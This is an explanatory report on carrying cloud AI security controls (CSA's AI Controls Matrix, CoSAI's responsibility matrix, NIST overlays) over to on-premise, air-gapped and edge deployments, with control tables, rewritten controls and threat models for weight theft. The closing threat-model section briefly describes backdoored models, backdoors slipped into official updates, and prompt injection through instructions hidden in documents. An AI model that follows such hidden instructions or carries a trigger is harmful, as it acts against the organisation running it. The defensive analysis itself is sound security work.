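# Adapting Cloud AI Security Controls to On-Premise and Edge Deployments

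## What changes when an AI system leaves the cloud?

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to and an auditor can check. It may be technical, such as disk encryption, or procedural, such as a rule that two people approve every change. A control framework is a published catalogue of controls, usually with guidance on who owns each one and how to audit it. Most AI security frameworks assume that a provider runs the model in its own guarded, always-connected data centre. Many organisations also run models on servers in their own buildings (on-premise), on networks with no connection to outside systems (air-gapped), or on or near the device where the data originates, such as a camera or phone (edge). Some cloud controls work equally well in those places, but others depend on something only the provider has, so the organisation must find a substitute or accept the gap.

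A model consists mainly of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output.

### What the provider does behind one request

Suppose a hospital clerk pastes a letter into an application that calls a hosted model and asks for a summary. The letter travels over an encrypted link to the provider's front-end servers, which check the caller's credentials and absorb floods of junk traffic. A filter may screen the letter before it reaches the model, and another may screen the summary on the way back. Microsoft builds such filters into its Azure OpenAI service.

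The provider usually keeps a record of the exchange. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Customers can have their content excluded only if they apply and OpenAI approves.

Providers use monitoring to ban users. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period. The total is better evidence of how widely Anthropic can enforce its policies than of how many attackers it found, because it covers breaches of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use the service. Anthropic can close these accounts because their requests pass through a service it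 controls.

The cloud provider also secures the building and the hardware. Google Cloud (2024), describing its infrastructure as a whole and not only its AI services, lists biometric identification, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Automated systems patch the servers' software, diagnose failing hardware and remove machines that fail an integrity check. Staff wipe retired drives in a process with two independent verifications and shred any that do not pass. Google can also centrally revoke a machine's identity, which stops it from authenticating to the management services around it.

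If a model version or filter is faulty, the cloud provider can withdraw it for every customer at once, because there is only one service to change.

### Inherited controls and shared responsibility

An inherited control is one that a customer counts as met because its provider operates it. A hospital, for instance, may tell an auditor that its provider guards the server. *Control inheritance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers any system that gets protection from controls, or portions of controls, that another entity develops, implements, assesses, authorises and monitors. In practice, a customer may inherit only part of a control. If the provider encrypts the disks while the customer decides who can read the files, an auditor has to check both.

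Cloud companies describe the split as shared responsibility. In Microsoft's version, the customer is always responsible for its data, endpoints (staff laptops and phones), accounts and access management. The rest depends on the service. For AI, Microsoft distinguishes the platform layer, which runs and safeguards the model and its weights, from the application built on it and from how people use that application. A customer of a finished AI product leaves the platform layer to the provider but still has to train its staff and protect its data.

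Off the cloud, responsibility for security is no longer split between provider and customer. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* states that an organisation with only on-premise systems is "100 percent responsible" for security and compliance. It adds that such organisations probably leave some of those responsibilities unmet because they lack resources. Microsoft sells cloud services, so this claim calls for some caution, but the explanation is plausible because a provider spreads the cost of guards and patching over all its customers, while a hospital running its own systems must cover it alone.

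A system outside the cloud can still inherit some controls, because NIST's definition allows the entity providing a control to be inside the same organisation. An AI team can inherit door locks and backup power from the hospital's facilities department, for example. NIST calls a safeguard that several systems inherit in this way a *common control*. However, someone on site now has to operate the control and produce the evidence for it.

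### The range of deployments

"On-premise" and "edge" cover very different situations. In the table, "holding the weights" means physically possessing a copy, whether or not the holder owns the model.

| Deployment | Who holds the hardware | Who holds the weights | Who can update the system | Live connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Yes |
| Rented cloud machine | Provider | Customer, on the provider's disks | Provider for the underlying host; customer for the model and its software | Yes |
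| Connected on-premise server | Customer | Customer | Customer, or a vendor working remotely | Usually |
| Air-gapped site | Customer, or an operator it appoints | The site | Whoever carries approved files in | No |
| Edge server in a shop, factory or clinic | Customer, often with no technical staff nearby | Each site | A central team or vendor, over the network | Usually, with gaps |
| Single device, such as a phone, camera or vehicle | Whoever has the device | Each device | The maker or app developer, when the device connects | Intermittent |
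| Very small device, such as a sensor | Whoever can reach it | Each device, inside its built-in software | The maker, sometimes only by replacing the unit | Rare or none |

Real products can fit more than one of these rows. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways to run Google's Gemini models on a customer's premises. In the connected version, the customer owns the hardware and Google manages the software, so the customer has custody of a machine that another company updates. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download its software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and verify a checksum before installing it. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* says a customer can appoint a third party to run the site.

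Microsoft supports large models at sites disconnected from its cloud (Microsoft, 2026). The management software that normally runs in the cloud runs instead on a virtual machine in the customer's building. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that the same product line also covers small language models on desktops, laptops and internet-connected devices.

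Even the connection to the cloud is a matter of degree. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* describes a service, run by local partners, that Google designed to keep working for up to 12 months after losing its link to the company. At the edge, partial connection is normal. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, defines edge AI as AI that runs and makes decisions on or near the device that produces the data. It adds that edge AI is often hybrid, with the device processing data locally but relying on the cloud for model updates, coordination, telemetry (the status data that devices report back) or fallback. This definition covers both a camera that recognises faces locally and fetches a new model every month and a camera that never connects, although their controls will have little in common.

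### Why organisations move AI off the cloud

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists five reasons for running AI outside the cloud: cost, choice of model, sovereignty (keeping data and systems under one's own jurisdiction), latency and the need to work while disconnected. For example, a system in a vehicle in a tunnel or on a ship at sea has to keep working without a signal.

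Local processing removes the trip across the network from latency, the delay before an answer arrives, but requests still have to queue for the processor. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, loaded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters onto a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and simulated growing numbers of users. The median wait for the first word-fragment was 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users and about 12 seconds with 500. A hosted service can route extra traffic to more machines, but an on-premise deployment is limited to the hardware already installed.

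Data location matters most to organisations under strict rules. In a survey of 1,402 senior IT decision-makers, Google Cloud's *State of infrastructure in the agentic AI era* (2026) found that 48% prioritised infrastructure with controls over where data resides, and 52% combined on-premise systems with several clouds. Google sells products for both purposes, and the survey covered only companies that already ran generative AI or planned to within a year. Hosted services also now offer some control over data location. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for storage and, in some regions, for inference, although account, billing and usage data may still leave it.

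The evidence on cost conflicts, mostly because the studies assume different hardware and different levels of use. Olympio and colleagues divided the monthly price of their machine, about $2,241, by a hosted service's price per token (a word or part of one) to find the break-even volume. At $0.60 per million tokens, the machine would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to pay for itself, but it could process only about 288 million. The machine was rented from a cloud provider, so the result applies more to running one's own model than to owning hardware.

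*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found the opposite on hardware the organisation owns. The same workload cost 2 to 26 times less on a system with eight recent GPUs than through a cloud service. Models that activate only part of their weights for each token gained from higher throughput. For one of them, Qwen3-235B, the cost of a benchmark run fell from $92.07 to $6.85.

Whether running a model locally saves money can depend on how heavily the hardware is used. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one developer for 28 days with a hosted Claude model and then 28 days with an open-weight GLM model on local GPUs. The local set-up cut total cost by 40.1% when other teams shared the GPUs, but it would have cost 43.8% more than the hosted service if the GPUs had been reserved for this work. Fixes also rose from 45.9% of code changes in the hosted period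 to 74.9% in the local period. The model and the coding tool changed too, so that increase cannot be attributed to location alone.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that on-premise deployment breaks even after a few months for small models, about two years for medium ones and five years for large ones. Prices have changed since then, but the more lasting problem is that the estimate covers hardware and electricity and leaves out staff and maintenance, which would make up most of the cost of replacing inherited controls.

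### What improves and what is lost

Moving an AI system out of the cloud has privacy and reliability benefits. Prompts and documents can stay in the building, and no provider keeps a 30-day log of them. Fewer outside companies handle the data, so fewer can leak it or receive a court order for it. The system also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

Running an AI system locally does not guarantee privacy. The Canadian Centre warns that many devices ship with cloud services switched on, so an owner cannot be sure that everything stays local without checking the outgoing traffic. It also notes that local processing can expose the model and its data to attackers, and that offline operation can delay patching and oversight. According to Microsoft's edge guidance, disconnected sites cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud.

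Losing the vendor's remote access can be both a benefit and a risk. Google advertises that it cannot remotely access or shut down its air-gapped product. That is a reason for a government worried about foreign pressure to buy it, but it also means no outside party can intervene if someone misuses the model inside the site. The customer can still shut down its own server, but if the weights are stolen, nobody can shut down the copy.

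Much of the defence therefore depends on hardware that protects its contents from people with physical access to it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that should prevent the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from reading or altering the code and data inside. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which firmware and software a machine is running, which lets a model's owner check the machine before sending it the weights. A side channel leaks information through physical or timing behaviour, such as power use or radio emissions, which an attacker who can touch the device is well placed to measure.

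### Four assumptions behind cloud controls

Cloud controls depend on four conditions: physical custody of the hardware, a live connection, a central view of all use, and ample computing resources. A deployment outside the cloud can lack some of these and keep others. For example, a bank's air-gapped server room has locked doors and can have plenty of GPUs, but it has no outside connection. A phone is online most of the day, but it is in the physical custody of someone its maker doesn't know.

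Physical custody means that strangers cannot touch the machine. Google's drive shredding works because a drive cannot leave the building without passing Google's staff. A camera on a lamp post has no such checkpoint, so a thief can take it home and work on it for as long as necessary.

A live connection lets the provider patch a flaw or revoke a credential within hours. Without one, a device keeps accepting revoked credentials until someone updates it, and the operator may not know which devices are out of date.

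A cloud provider's view of activity across all its customers is the easiest thing to overlook when a system leaves the cloud, because it never appears on an invoice. A provider can notice the same suspicious prompt arriving from 300 accounts. A hospital that runs its own model sees only its own staff's activity, and the publisher of an openly released model may see none.

A provider with ample computing power can spend some of it on safeguards, such as a second model that screens the first one's output. Local hardware may have none to spare. The GLM model in the study by Peng and colleagues takes up about 465 GB and needs four data-centre GPUs. At the cheaper end, Pan and colleagues assign a model that needs 32 GB to a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, which leaves no room for the text the model is working on, let alone for a second model.

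## Which cloud AI controls transfer, and which do not?

When an organisation moves an AI system out of the cloud, it has to work out which controls its provider handled and whether it can take them over. The main published frameworks cover this unevenly.

### The frameworks as they stand

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing. The matrix has 247 controls, four more than the 2025 version, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It contains all of the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix and adds a 13-control domain on model security. It therefore covers doors, cables, laptops, encryption keys and backups as well as models.

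AIUC-1, a narrower certification for AI agents, has no counterpart for 104 of the AICM's 247 controls. Bregkou attributes 97 of these gaps to a deliberate choice to leave physical security, staff devices, business continuity and similar matters to general security standards. Moving off the cloud disrupts these areas, so the AICM is a better starting point than a framework that covers only the model.

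The Cloud Security Alliance describes its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) as a "vendor-agnostic framework for cloud-based AI systems". The matrix defines five roles: the model provider, which trains the model; the orchestrated service provider, which runs the platform that serves it; the application provider; the AI customer; and the cloud service provider, which supplies the infrastructure. A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own server fills at least three of these roles, and no single role covers everything it does.

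AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's federal information security office (BSI), has the same limitation. Bregkou finds no gap between AIC4 and the AICM for 210 of the 247 controls (85%), because both extend an existing set of cloud controls to AI. This agreement is little evidence that either catalogue would work on-premise, such as in a hospital.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS Open, published the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) to address who is accountable for each part of an AI system. The framework's guiding principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. It divides the system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also compares four ways of buying AI, from a managed application such as ChatGPT, through managed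 platforms for models and for agents, to rented infrastructure such as a virtual machine on Amazon EC2. The comparison does not include on-premise systems.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, through a series of overlays, each a selection of controls adjusted for one kind of system. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI: predictive models, language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers.

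NIST has not yet published a finished overlay. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of an overview volume and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). When NIST updated the project page in October, the page listed neither draft. NIST plans to release the generative AI overlay after these volumes and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

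Unlike the AICM and CoSAI, NIST's outline explicitly includes on-premise models. Its two use cases, predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job applicants, each cover both an on-premise model and one hosted by a third party. The template for each control also has space for advice specific to either setting, but none of the 11 controls that the outline works through includes any yet.

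The outline also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate baseline of controls. A hospital leaving the cloud may have inherited part of that baseline from its provider, including locks and backup power. It would have to rebuild that part to meet the overlay's assumption.

### Sorting the controls

When a system leaves the cloud, each control falls into one of four groups:

- It is unchanged if neither the person responsible nor the method depends on the provider.
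- It has a new owner if the organisation can do what the provider did, in much the same way.
- It needs a new mechanism if the aim still matters but the old method no longer works.
- It is not applicable if the risk it addresses has gone.

A control belongs in the last group only if the risk it addresses is absent. Nobody can post guards around a camera on a lamp post, but marking the physical security controls "not applicable" would remove theft from the audit even though that risk has grown. By contrast, the AICM's lock-screen control, UEM-06, does not apply to a camera with no screen, because it covers devices that people use interactively.

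The table sorts 15 controls for two settings: an air-gapped server in a hospital's own locked room, and a field device, such as a street camera, that connects only intermittently and that its owner manages without a vendor. The requirements summarise the control texts in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). The sorting is inferred from those texts and is not the Alliance's own. Where a control's owner and mechanism both change, the table gives the mechanism, which is usually harder to replace.

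| Control | Requirement | Air-gapped server | Field device | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-12, open models | Assess the risks of open models and review them periodically | Unchanged | Unchanged | The organisation has to assess the model and its publisher wherever the model runs. |
| CEK-04, encryption algorithms | Use standard algorithms suited to the data and its risks | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same standards apply on any machine. |
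| DCS-10, secure areas | Admit only authorised people; monitor every way in and out | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital can guard a room as a provider does. A lamp post has no room, so the device has to protect its own contents. |
| LOG-13, physical access logs | Record physical access in an auditable system | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital's badge system can keep the record. The device needs a sensor that registers when someone opens the case. |
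| LOG-05, log monitoring | Correlate security logs and act on anomalies | New owner | New mechanism | Hospital staff can analyse logs on site. The device has to store its logs until it connects. |
| LOG-15, input monitoring | Log the content and metadata of all inputs | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital has to turn on logging in its own model server. A camera has no room for every frame, so its owner must decide what to keep. |
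| LOG-16, output monitoring | Log the content and metadata of all outputs | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital's server can log answers as a provider's would. A camera can keep its short alerts in full, but nobody can review them until it connects. |
| MDS-08, integrity checks | Compare checksums of model files at least annually and after any change of hands | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital now holds the files. Anyone who alters a device's software can make it report the right checksum, so the check has to start in hardware. |
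| BCR-11, spare equipment | Keep critical spares both locally and at a distance | New owner | New mechanism | The hospital has to buy a second server. For cameras, spare units in a storeroom are more practical than a duplicate on every post. |
| LOG-06, clocks | Use a reliable time source on all relevant systems | New mechanism | New mechanism | The server needs a local reference clock. The device has to keep time alone and correct it when it connects. |
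| MDS-09, model signing | Sign models; verify the signature at every transfer and load | New mechanism | New mechanism | Signatures can be verified offline, but a warning that someone has stolen the signing key has to arrive by another route. |
| TVM-05, detection updates | Update detection tools and threat signatures at least weekly | New mechanism | New mechanism | No live feed reaches the server, and the device may be offline for more than a week. |
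| UEM-13, remote wipe | Be able to delete company data remotely from managed devices | New mechanism | New mechanism | A machine stolen from an isolated network cannot receive the command, and a thief can keep a camera offline. |
| CEK-08, customer-managed keys | Providers must let customers manage their own encryption keys | Not applicable | Not applicable | The organisation already holds the keys. It still has to generate, rotate and destroy them properly under other controls. |
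| CCC-05, change agreements | Limit by contract the changes a provider can make to a customer's environment | Not applicable | Not applicable | No outside party can change the system. The control applies again if a vendor manages it remotely. |

Seven of these controls need only a new owner on the hospital's server but a new mechanism on the camera. This is because the hospital has lost its connection to a provider but still has physical custody of the machine, while the camera's owner has neither a connection nor custody for most of the day. The 15 examples illustrate the range of the 247 and are not a representative sample.

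The same control can require far more work when an organisation runs the model itself. TVM-03 requires monthly checks for vulnerabilities on all "organizationally managed assets". For a hospital using a hosted model, those assets are mainly laptops and the application that calls the model. If the hospital runs the model itself, they also include the server, the graphics drivers and the model-serving software. NIST warns that the specialised libraries in predictive AI systems change frequently and that ordinary scanning tools may need adapting to cover them.

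A control can be just as expensive when it passes to a new owner. Peng and colleagues ran the GLM model on four data-centre GPUs, and a full spare at a distant site under BCR-11 would require four more. The hospital would also have to protect a second copy of the weights from theft at that site.

Sorting existing controls does not reveal missing ones. Bregkou lists protecting weights among the aims of the model security domain, but none of the domain's 13 controls expressly requires keeping the weights secret from the person holding the machine. The general encryption controls come closest. This omission matters most when a vendor installs a proprietary model on a customer's server. CEK-08 gives customers their own keys so that they can limit their provider's access to data, whereas this vendor needs a way to use keys on the customer's machine without letting the customer read the weights.

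### Are the frameworks already neutral?

Many AICM controls state an aim and leave the method open, so one could argue that the AICM needs no adaptation. LOG-06, for example, reads in full, "Use a reliable time source across all relevant information processing systems." An auditor can apply it to a data centre, a ship or a camera.

The guidance for AI customers also addresses local systems. For AIS-07, which covers fixing application flaws, the Cloud Security Alliance notes that customers often deploy AI applications on-premises and tells auditors to inspect their patch records. For BCR-06, which covers continuity exercises, it asks whether the organisation has tested downloaded models and locally stored data.

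The difficulty arises when an auditor asks who performs a control and what would prove it. The AICM has 18 data-centre controls. For ten of them, the customer guidance tells the auditor to examine only the organisation's dealings with its providers, such as purchasing policies, contracts and security documents. Under DCS-10, for example, the auditor checks whether the customer requires its AI providers to use data centres with certified access controls, and then looks for evidence such as a completed questionnaire. If an auditor followed this guidance literally at a hospital with its own server, they would not inspect the hospital's server room.

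The same problem is more dangerous in MDS-02, which covers scanning model files for malicious content. The control calls for a scan at every handover, but its customer guidance covers only whether the providers scan their files. A hospital that downloads a model from a public repository is the last party able to scan it before it runs, yet an auditor using that guidance would not ask whether the hospital had done so.

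The volumes for other roles name cloud products as examples of evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggests checking staff training on the audit logs of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) includes a check on whether hosting environments such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's have had a separate cloud security audit. Because these products are only examples and both volumes call for professional judgment, a competent auditor could substitute a local log server for a cloud one.

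The hospital now does much of a cloud provider's work, so it could also borrow tests from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*. That volume treats AIS-14, which protects temporary stores of data in AI systems, largely as a matter of keeping customers apart on shared processors. Most of those tests are irrelevant to a server with one customer, but some still matter if the hospital's psychiatric and billing departments use the same model, because one department's text should not reach the other.

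A few control texts are not neutral. TVM-05 sets a weekly deadline that depends on a regular supply of updates. UEM-13 requires a remote command. CEK-08 and CCC-05 presuppose a provider, and DCS-07 requires a list of assets at "the service provider's sites". The objection is therefore right about most of the control texts in the table, but wrong about the ownership and evidence that make a control auditable. For most controls on a server, an organisation can keep the AICM's wording and rewrite the owner and the test. On a field device, it will more often have to rewrite the wording too.

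### Two controls rewritten

DCS-10 and TVM-05 are examples of controls that need a lot of rewriting, because DCS-10 assumes physical custody and TVM-05 assumes a live connection. The versions below are illustrations, and an organisation would set its own time limits according to its risks.

In the original, DCS-10 admits only authorised people to secure areas and requires the organisation to restrict, document and monitor all entrances and exits. For the hospital's air-gapped server it could become:

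> The facilities manager keeps the AI server, its backup drives and the workstation for importing files in a locked room. Only people on the access list may enter alone. The system owner approves the list and reviews it every three months. The door system records every entry and exit, and the facilities manager keeps the records for one year. Someone on the list escorts all visitors and repair engineers and notes which machines they touch. No drive leaves the room until two people have confirmed that it is blank or destroyed. For evidence, the auditor checks the access list, door records for a sample of days, escort notes and disposal records, and visits the room.

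For the street camera it could become:

The fleet manager assumes that a stranger can reach, open and remove any device. Installers mount each device in a locked case, out of easy reach. The device encrypts its stored weights, recordings and credentials, and its hardware releases the decryption keys only to approved software. Each device has its own keys and credentials, so opening one does not unlock the others. A sensor records when the case is opened, and the device reports it at the next connection. Technicians inspect every device twice a year. If a device is missing or shows signs of tampering, the fleet manager revokes its credentials within one working day and treats everything on it as exposed. The evidence for these controls consists of the device inventory, inspection and revocation records, and the results of a test in which an independent specialist tries to extract data from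 a sample device.

The server version has the same aim as the original control and differs mainly in its owner and evidence. The camera version is meant to limit what strangers gain from reaching the device, since it cannot keep them away. It is therefore a compensating control, a different safeguard that an organisation accepts because it cannot apply the original one. Someone with authority should accept the remaining risk in writing, because encryption and sensors do not protect a camera on a lamp post as well as a guarded building would.

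TVM-05 requires organisations to update detection tools, threat signatures and indicators of compromise (traces that known attacks leave behind) "on a weekly, or more frequent basis". For the air-gapped server it could become:

> Each week, the security officer uses a separate connected machine to download the latest updates for every detection tool on the isolated network. A second person verifies that each file comes from the tool's supplier and carries it in through the approved transfer procedure. The security officer installs the updates within two working days. If any tool's threat data is more than 14 days old, the security officer tells the system owner, and nobody imports other files or models until the data is current. As evidence, the auditor uses the transfer log and the version and date of the threat data, read directly from each tool.

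The important change is replacing the update schedule with an age limit. A connected system downloads and installs an update at almost the same time. With an isolated system, a team could download updates every Monday and leave them uninstalled for two months. An age limit would expose this delay, which would not appear in a record of weekly downloads.

Each weekly transfer could carry something harmful across the air gap. A site that imports little else could reasonably choose monthly transfers and a longer age limit, but its operators would have to explain why the benefit of fewer transfers outweighs the risk of older threat data.

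For the street camera, TVM-05 could become:

Each device blocks any software or model that the fleet manager has not approved. Every week, the fleet manager checks the software versions in the device inventory, including those of offline devices, against newly published flaws and threats. Devices fetch new detection rules whenever they connect and refuse any set older than the one they have. If a device has not connected for 30 days, the fleet manager opens an investigation. After 90 days, a technician visits the device or the fleet manager revokes its credentials so that other systems stop trusting its data. The evidence for these controls consists of the weekly comparisons, the date of each device's last connection, and a physical check that sample devices run the versions in the inventory.

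This keeps the weekly task but moves it to the fleet manager's office, which is always online. The camera itself relies on a short list of permitted programs, which suits a machine that does one job. Such a list would be less practical on a general-purpose laptop, whose user needs to install new software.

### An on-premise column for CoSAI's matrix

Extending CoSAI's matrix is harder than adding "customer" to every cell, because its existing entries for rented infrastructure contradict each other. The matrix marks all five layers in that column "Customer-owned", which its legend defines as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider. In the provider's row, it marks the same layers "Provider-managed", which the legend defines as operated by the provider, with the customer inheriting the controls.

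CoSAI answers most of this question in an appendix that lists the customer's and the provider's duties. A customer renting infrastructure is responsible for the operating system, the model-serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring. The provider supplies the computing hardware, storage and networks, isolates customers from one another, and runs the underlying system for identities and permissions. An organisation takes on the provider's duties when it moves from a rented machine to its own.

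The first four columns of the table show the customer's responsibility in CoSAI's matrix. The on-premise column is inferred from CoSAI's definitions and is not part of the framework.

| Layer | Managed application | Managed platform | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure | On-premise (inferred, not CoSAI's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | The organisation, which now also has to show that its own platform complies with the rules |
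| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned | The organisation, which now also controls where data resides and keeps departments' data apart |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned | The application's developer for the application; the organisation's IT team for identities and permissions |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned | The internal infrastructure team, from the building and hardware up to the guardrails |
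| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned | The model's publisher for training, documentation and disclosing flaws; the organisation for choosing, checking, installing and withdrawing the model |

The platform row has some support in the framework, because CoSAI's definition of an AI platform provider includes "internal infrastructure teams". The hospital's IT department therefore becomes a provider to the wards, with duties such as reporting incidents to them and agreeing with them how much downtime is acceptable. CoSAI expects attestations for this layer, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a service provider's controls. A hospital department is unlikely to have one, so it has to rely more on its configuration records, logs and test results as evidence.

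The model row still includes an outside party because moving a model does not change who trained it. In CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a malicious prompt, the model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to such prompts and for documenting known weaknesses. That accountability may help little if a hospital has downloaded an open model for free. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to contracts, regulation and internal policy, and the hospital may have no contract with the publisher beyond a licence. It should plan to find and handle the model's flaws itself.

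One column cannot describe every on-premise system. With Google's connected on-premise product, the customer and Google would have to split the platform row. For a fleet of cameras, the manufacturer may be the only party able to issue software updates. CoSAI expects most organisations to mix operating models and suggests defining the model for each component. Whoever fills in the column should also check that each accountable party can do the job. For example, a hospital cannot sensibly be accountable for patching a camera if only the manufacturer can sign the patch.

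## How does the threat model change?

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they stand to gain. In a cloud provider's threat model, outsiders can reach the AI model only through the service. Outside the cloud, some attackers already have physical access to the machine, and a few of them work at the site. An organisation that has assigned an owner to each control still has to decide which attackers each control must stop.

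### Four kinds of attacker

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers by the access they have. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, defines four profiles:

- Query access: the attacker chooses inputs and sees the outputs that the device normally gives. Someone who holds pictures up to a street camera has part of this access.
- Software control: the attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver, but not a protected area such as a TEE.
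- Device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging ports, measure its power use or emissions, and attempt limited fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes errors).
- Laboratory access: the attacker can also open the chip's packaging and place tiny probes on the circuits inside.

Oesch and colleagues warn against ranking these profiles as if a defence against device capture would also cover software control. Two older attacks, CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020), used only software to cause physical faults inside TEEs, by misusing the processor's power management. Conversely, a thief who holds a camera does not automatically control the code in its TEE. A product that withstands thieves may still be vulnerable to malware, so an auditor should ask about each profile separately.

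A profile describes an attacker's access but not their effort. Oesch and colleagues therefore argue that a meaningful security claim states how many queries or side-channel measurements the attacker can make, how much time and equipment they have, and how many devices they have captured. An auditor cannot test the claim that "the weights are secure against theft." A usable claim, with invented figures, would be that a specialist with two cameras, $20,000 of equipment, six weeks and a million measurements failed to recover a working model.

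A security claim also has to be specific about what is protected, because a camera whose model weights stay secret can still misread a doctored road sign. Oesch and colleagues treat supply-chain compromise and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios because their main analysis of captured devices assumes an honest model owner and a sound release process. If someone inserts a backdoor into an official update, every device will accept it as genuine.

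### Three settings

Analysts of data-centre security have mostly ranked attackers by resources. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a report, co-written by the security company's chief executive and the research organisation RAND, that identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. RAND later extended the approach to developers' algorithmic insights, with five levels of attacker capacity and 44 attack vectors. Resources matter most when access is difficult, but an attacker needs only a ladder to reach a camera on a lamp post and begin an attack.

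*Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) contrasts cloud servers in hardened facilities with devices in factories, public spaces and remote sites, where attackers can extract keys, install malicious firmware or manipulate the device's surroundings to cause a malfunction. A customer's server room falls somewhere between the two. The table compares typical cases and is a synthesis, not a published classification.

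| Setting | Main assets | Likely attackers | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data centre | Weights of the provider's best models; data from many customers | Remote criminals and state groups; abusive account holders; bribed or planted staff | Theft of a very valuable model; exposure of many customers at once |
| Customer's server room | One organisation's documents and prompts; credentials for its internal systems; any proprietary or fine-tuned weights | Insiders; maintenance staff; intruders who reach a management controller; suppliers | Leaked records; altered answers; a copied vendor model. Usually limited to one organisation, unless a supplier serves many |
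| Device in public | Weights and software that the whole fleet may share; credentials; recent sensor data | Thieves; competitors; anyone who can buy or borrow a unit | Wrong decisions at one site; a copied model; a way into the other devices |

The entries for maintenance staff and management controllers are based on how companies build and service servers, not on studies of AI incidents. A repair engineer has a legitimate reason to open the case and may leave with a failed drive that still holds readable data. A management controller is a small separate computer on a server's main board. It lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main operating system is off. An intruder who takes it over can bypass the safeguards that run in that operating system. In a hosted service, the provider is responsible for securing this controller, and a hospital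 that has never run its own servers may not know it exists.

Suppliers and insiders can also cause faults deliberately. *AFarePart* (2025) lists insiders and malicious vendors, alongside people with physical access, as possible sources of faults that quietly reduce a model's accuracy. Locked doors do little to stop insiders or vendors, who have permission to enter or to send in equipment.

### When the owner and the operator distrust each other

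Customers of a hosted service have to trust the operator with their data. The operator usually owns the model or has a contract with the owner, so it has little reason to steal the weights.

If a vendor instead installs its proprietary model on a hospital's server, the hospital's administrators have software control and physical possession as part of their jobs. From the vendor's perspective, they fit two of the attacker profiles even if they have done nothing wrong. Microsoft distinguishes two ways the model could be stolen: someone may copy stored files and keys, or a compromised process may take the weights while they are decrypted in memory. Disk encryption helps only against the copying of stored files.

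The hospital also has reasons to distrust the vendor. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Even a model from an honest vendor can follow instructions hidden in a document, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that this will happen, and points out that at the edge the attack takes place in the same environment as the customer's data, credentials and connections to physical systems.

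Each party therefore wants evidence about something the other controls. The vendor wants attestation of what the machine is running before releasing the weights. The hospital wants evidence of the model's provenance (who built it and how) before loading it. Both kinds of evidence are necessary because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a trustworthy model can run on a compromised machine.

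The two parties' protections can also conflict. If the vendor encrypts the weights to keep the hospital from reading them, the hospital cannot perform the scan for malicious content that the AICM's MDS-02 requires. It has to accept the vendor's evidence or test the model from the outside, and outside tests can miss a backdoor if none of them includes its trigger. A contract for a proprietary on-premise model should specify who inspects the model and what the customer can see.

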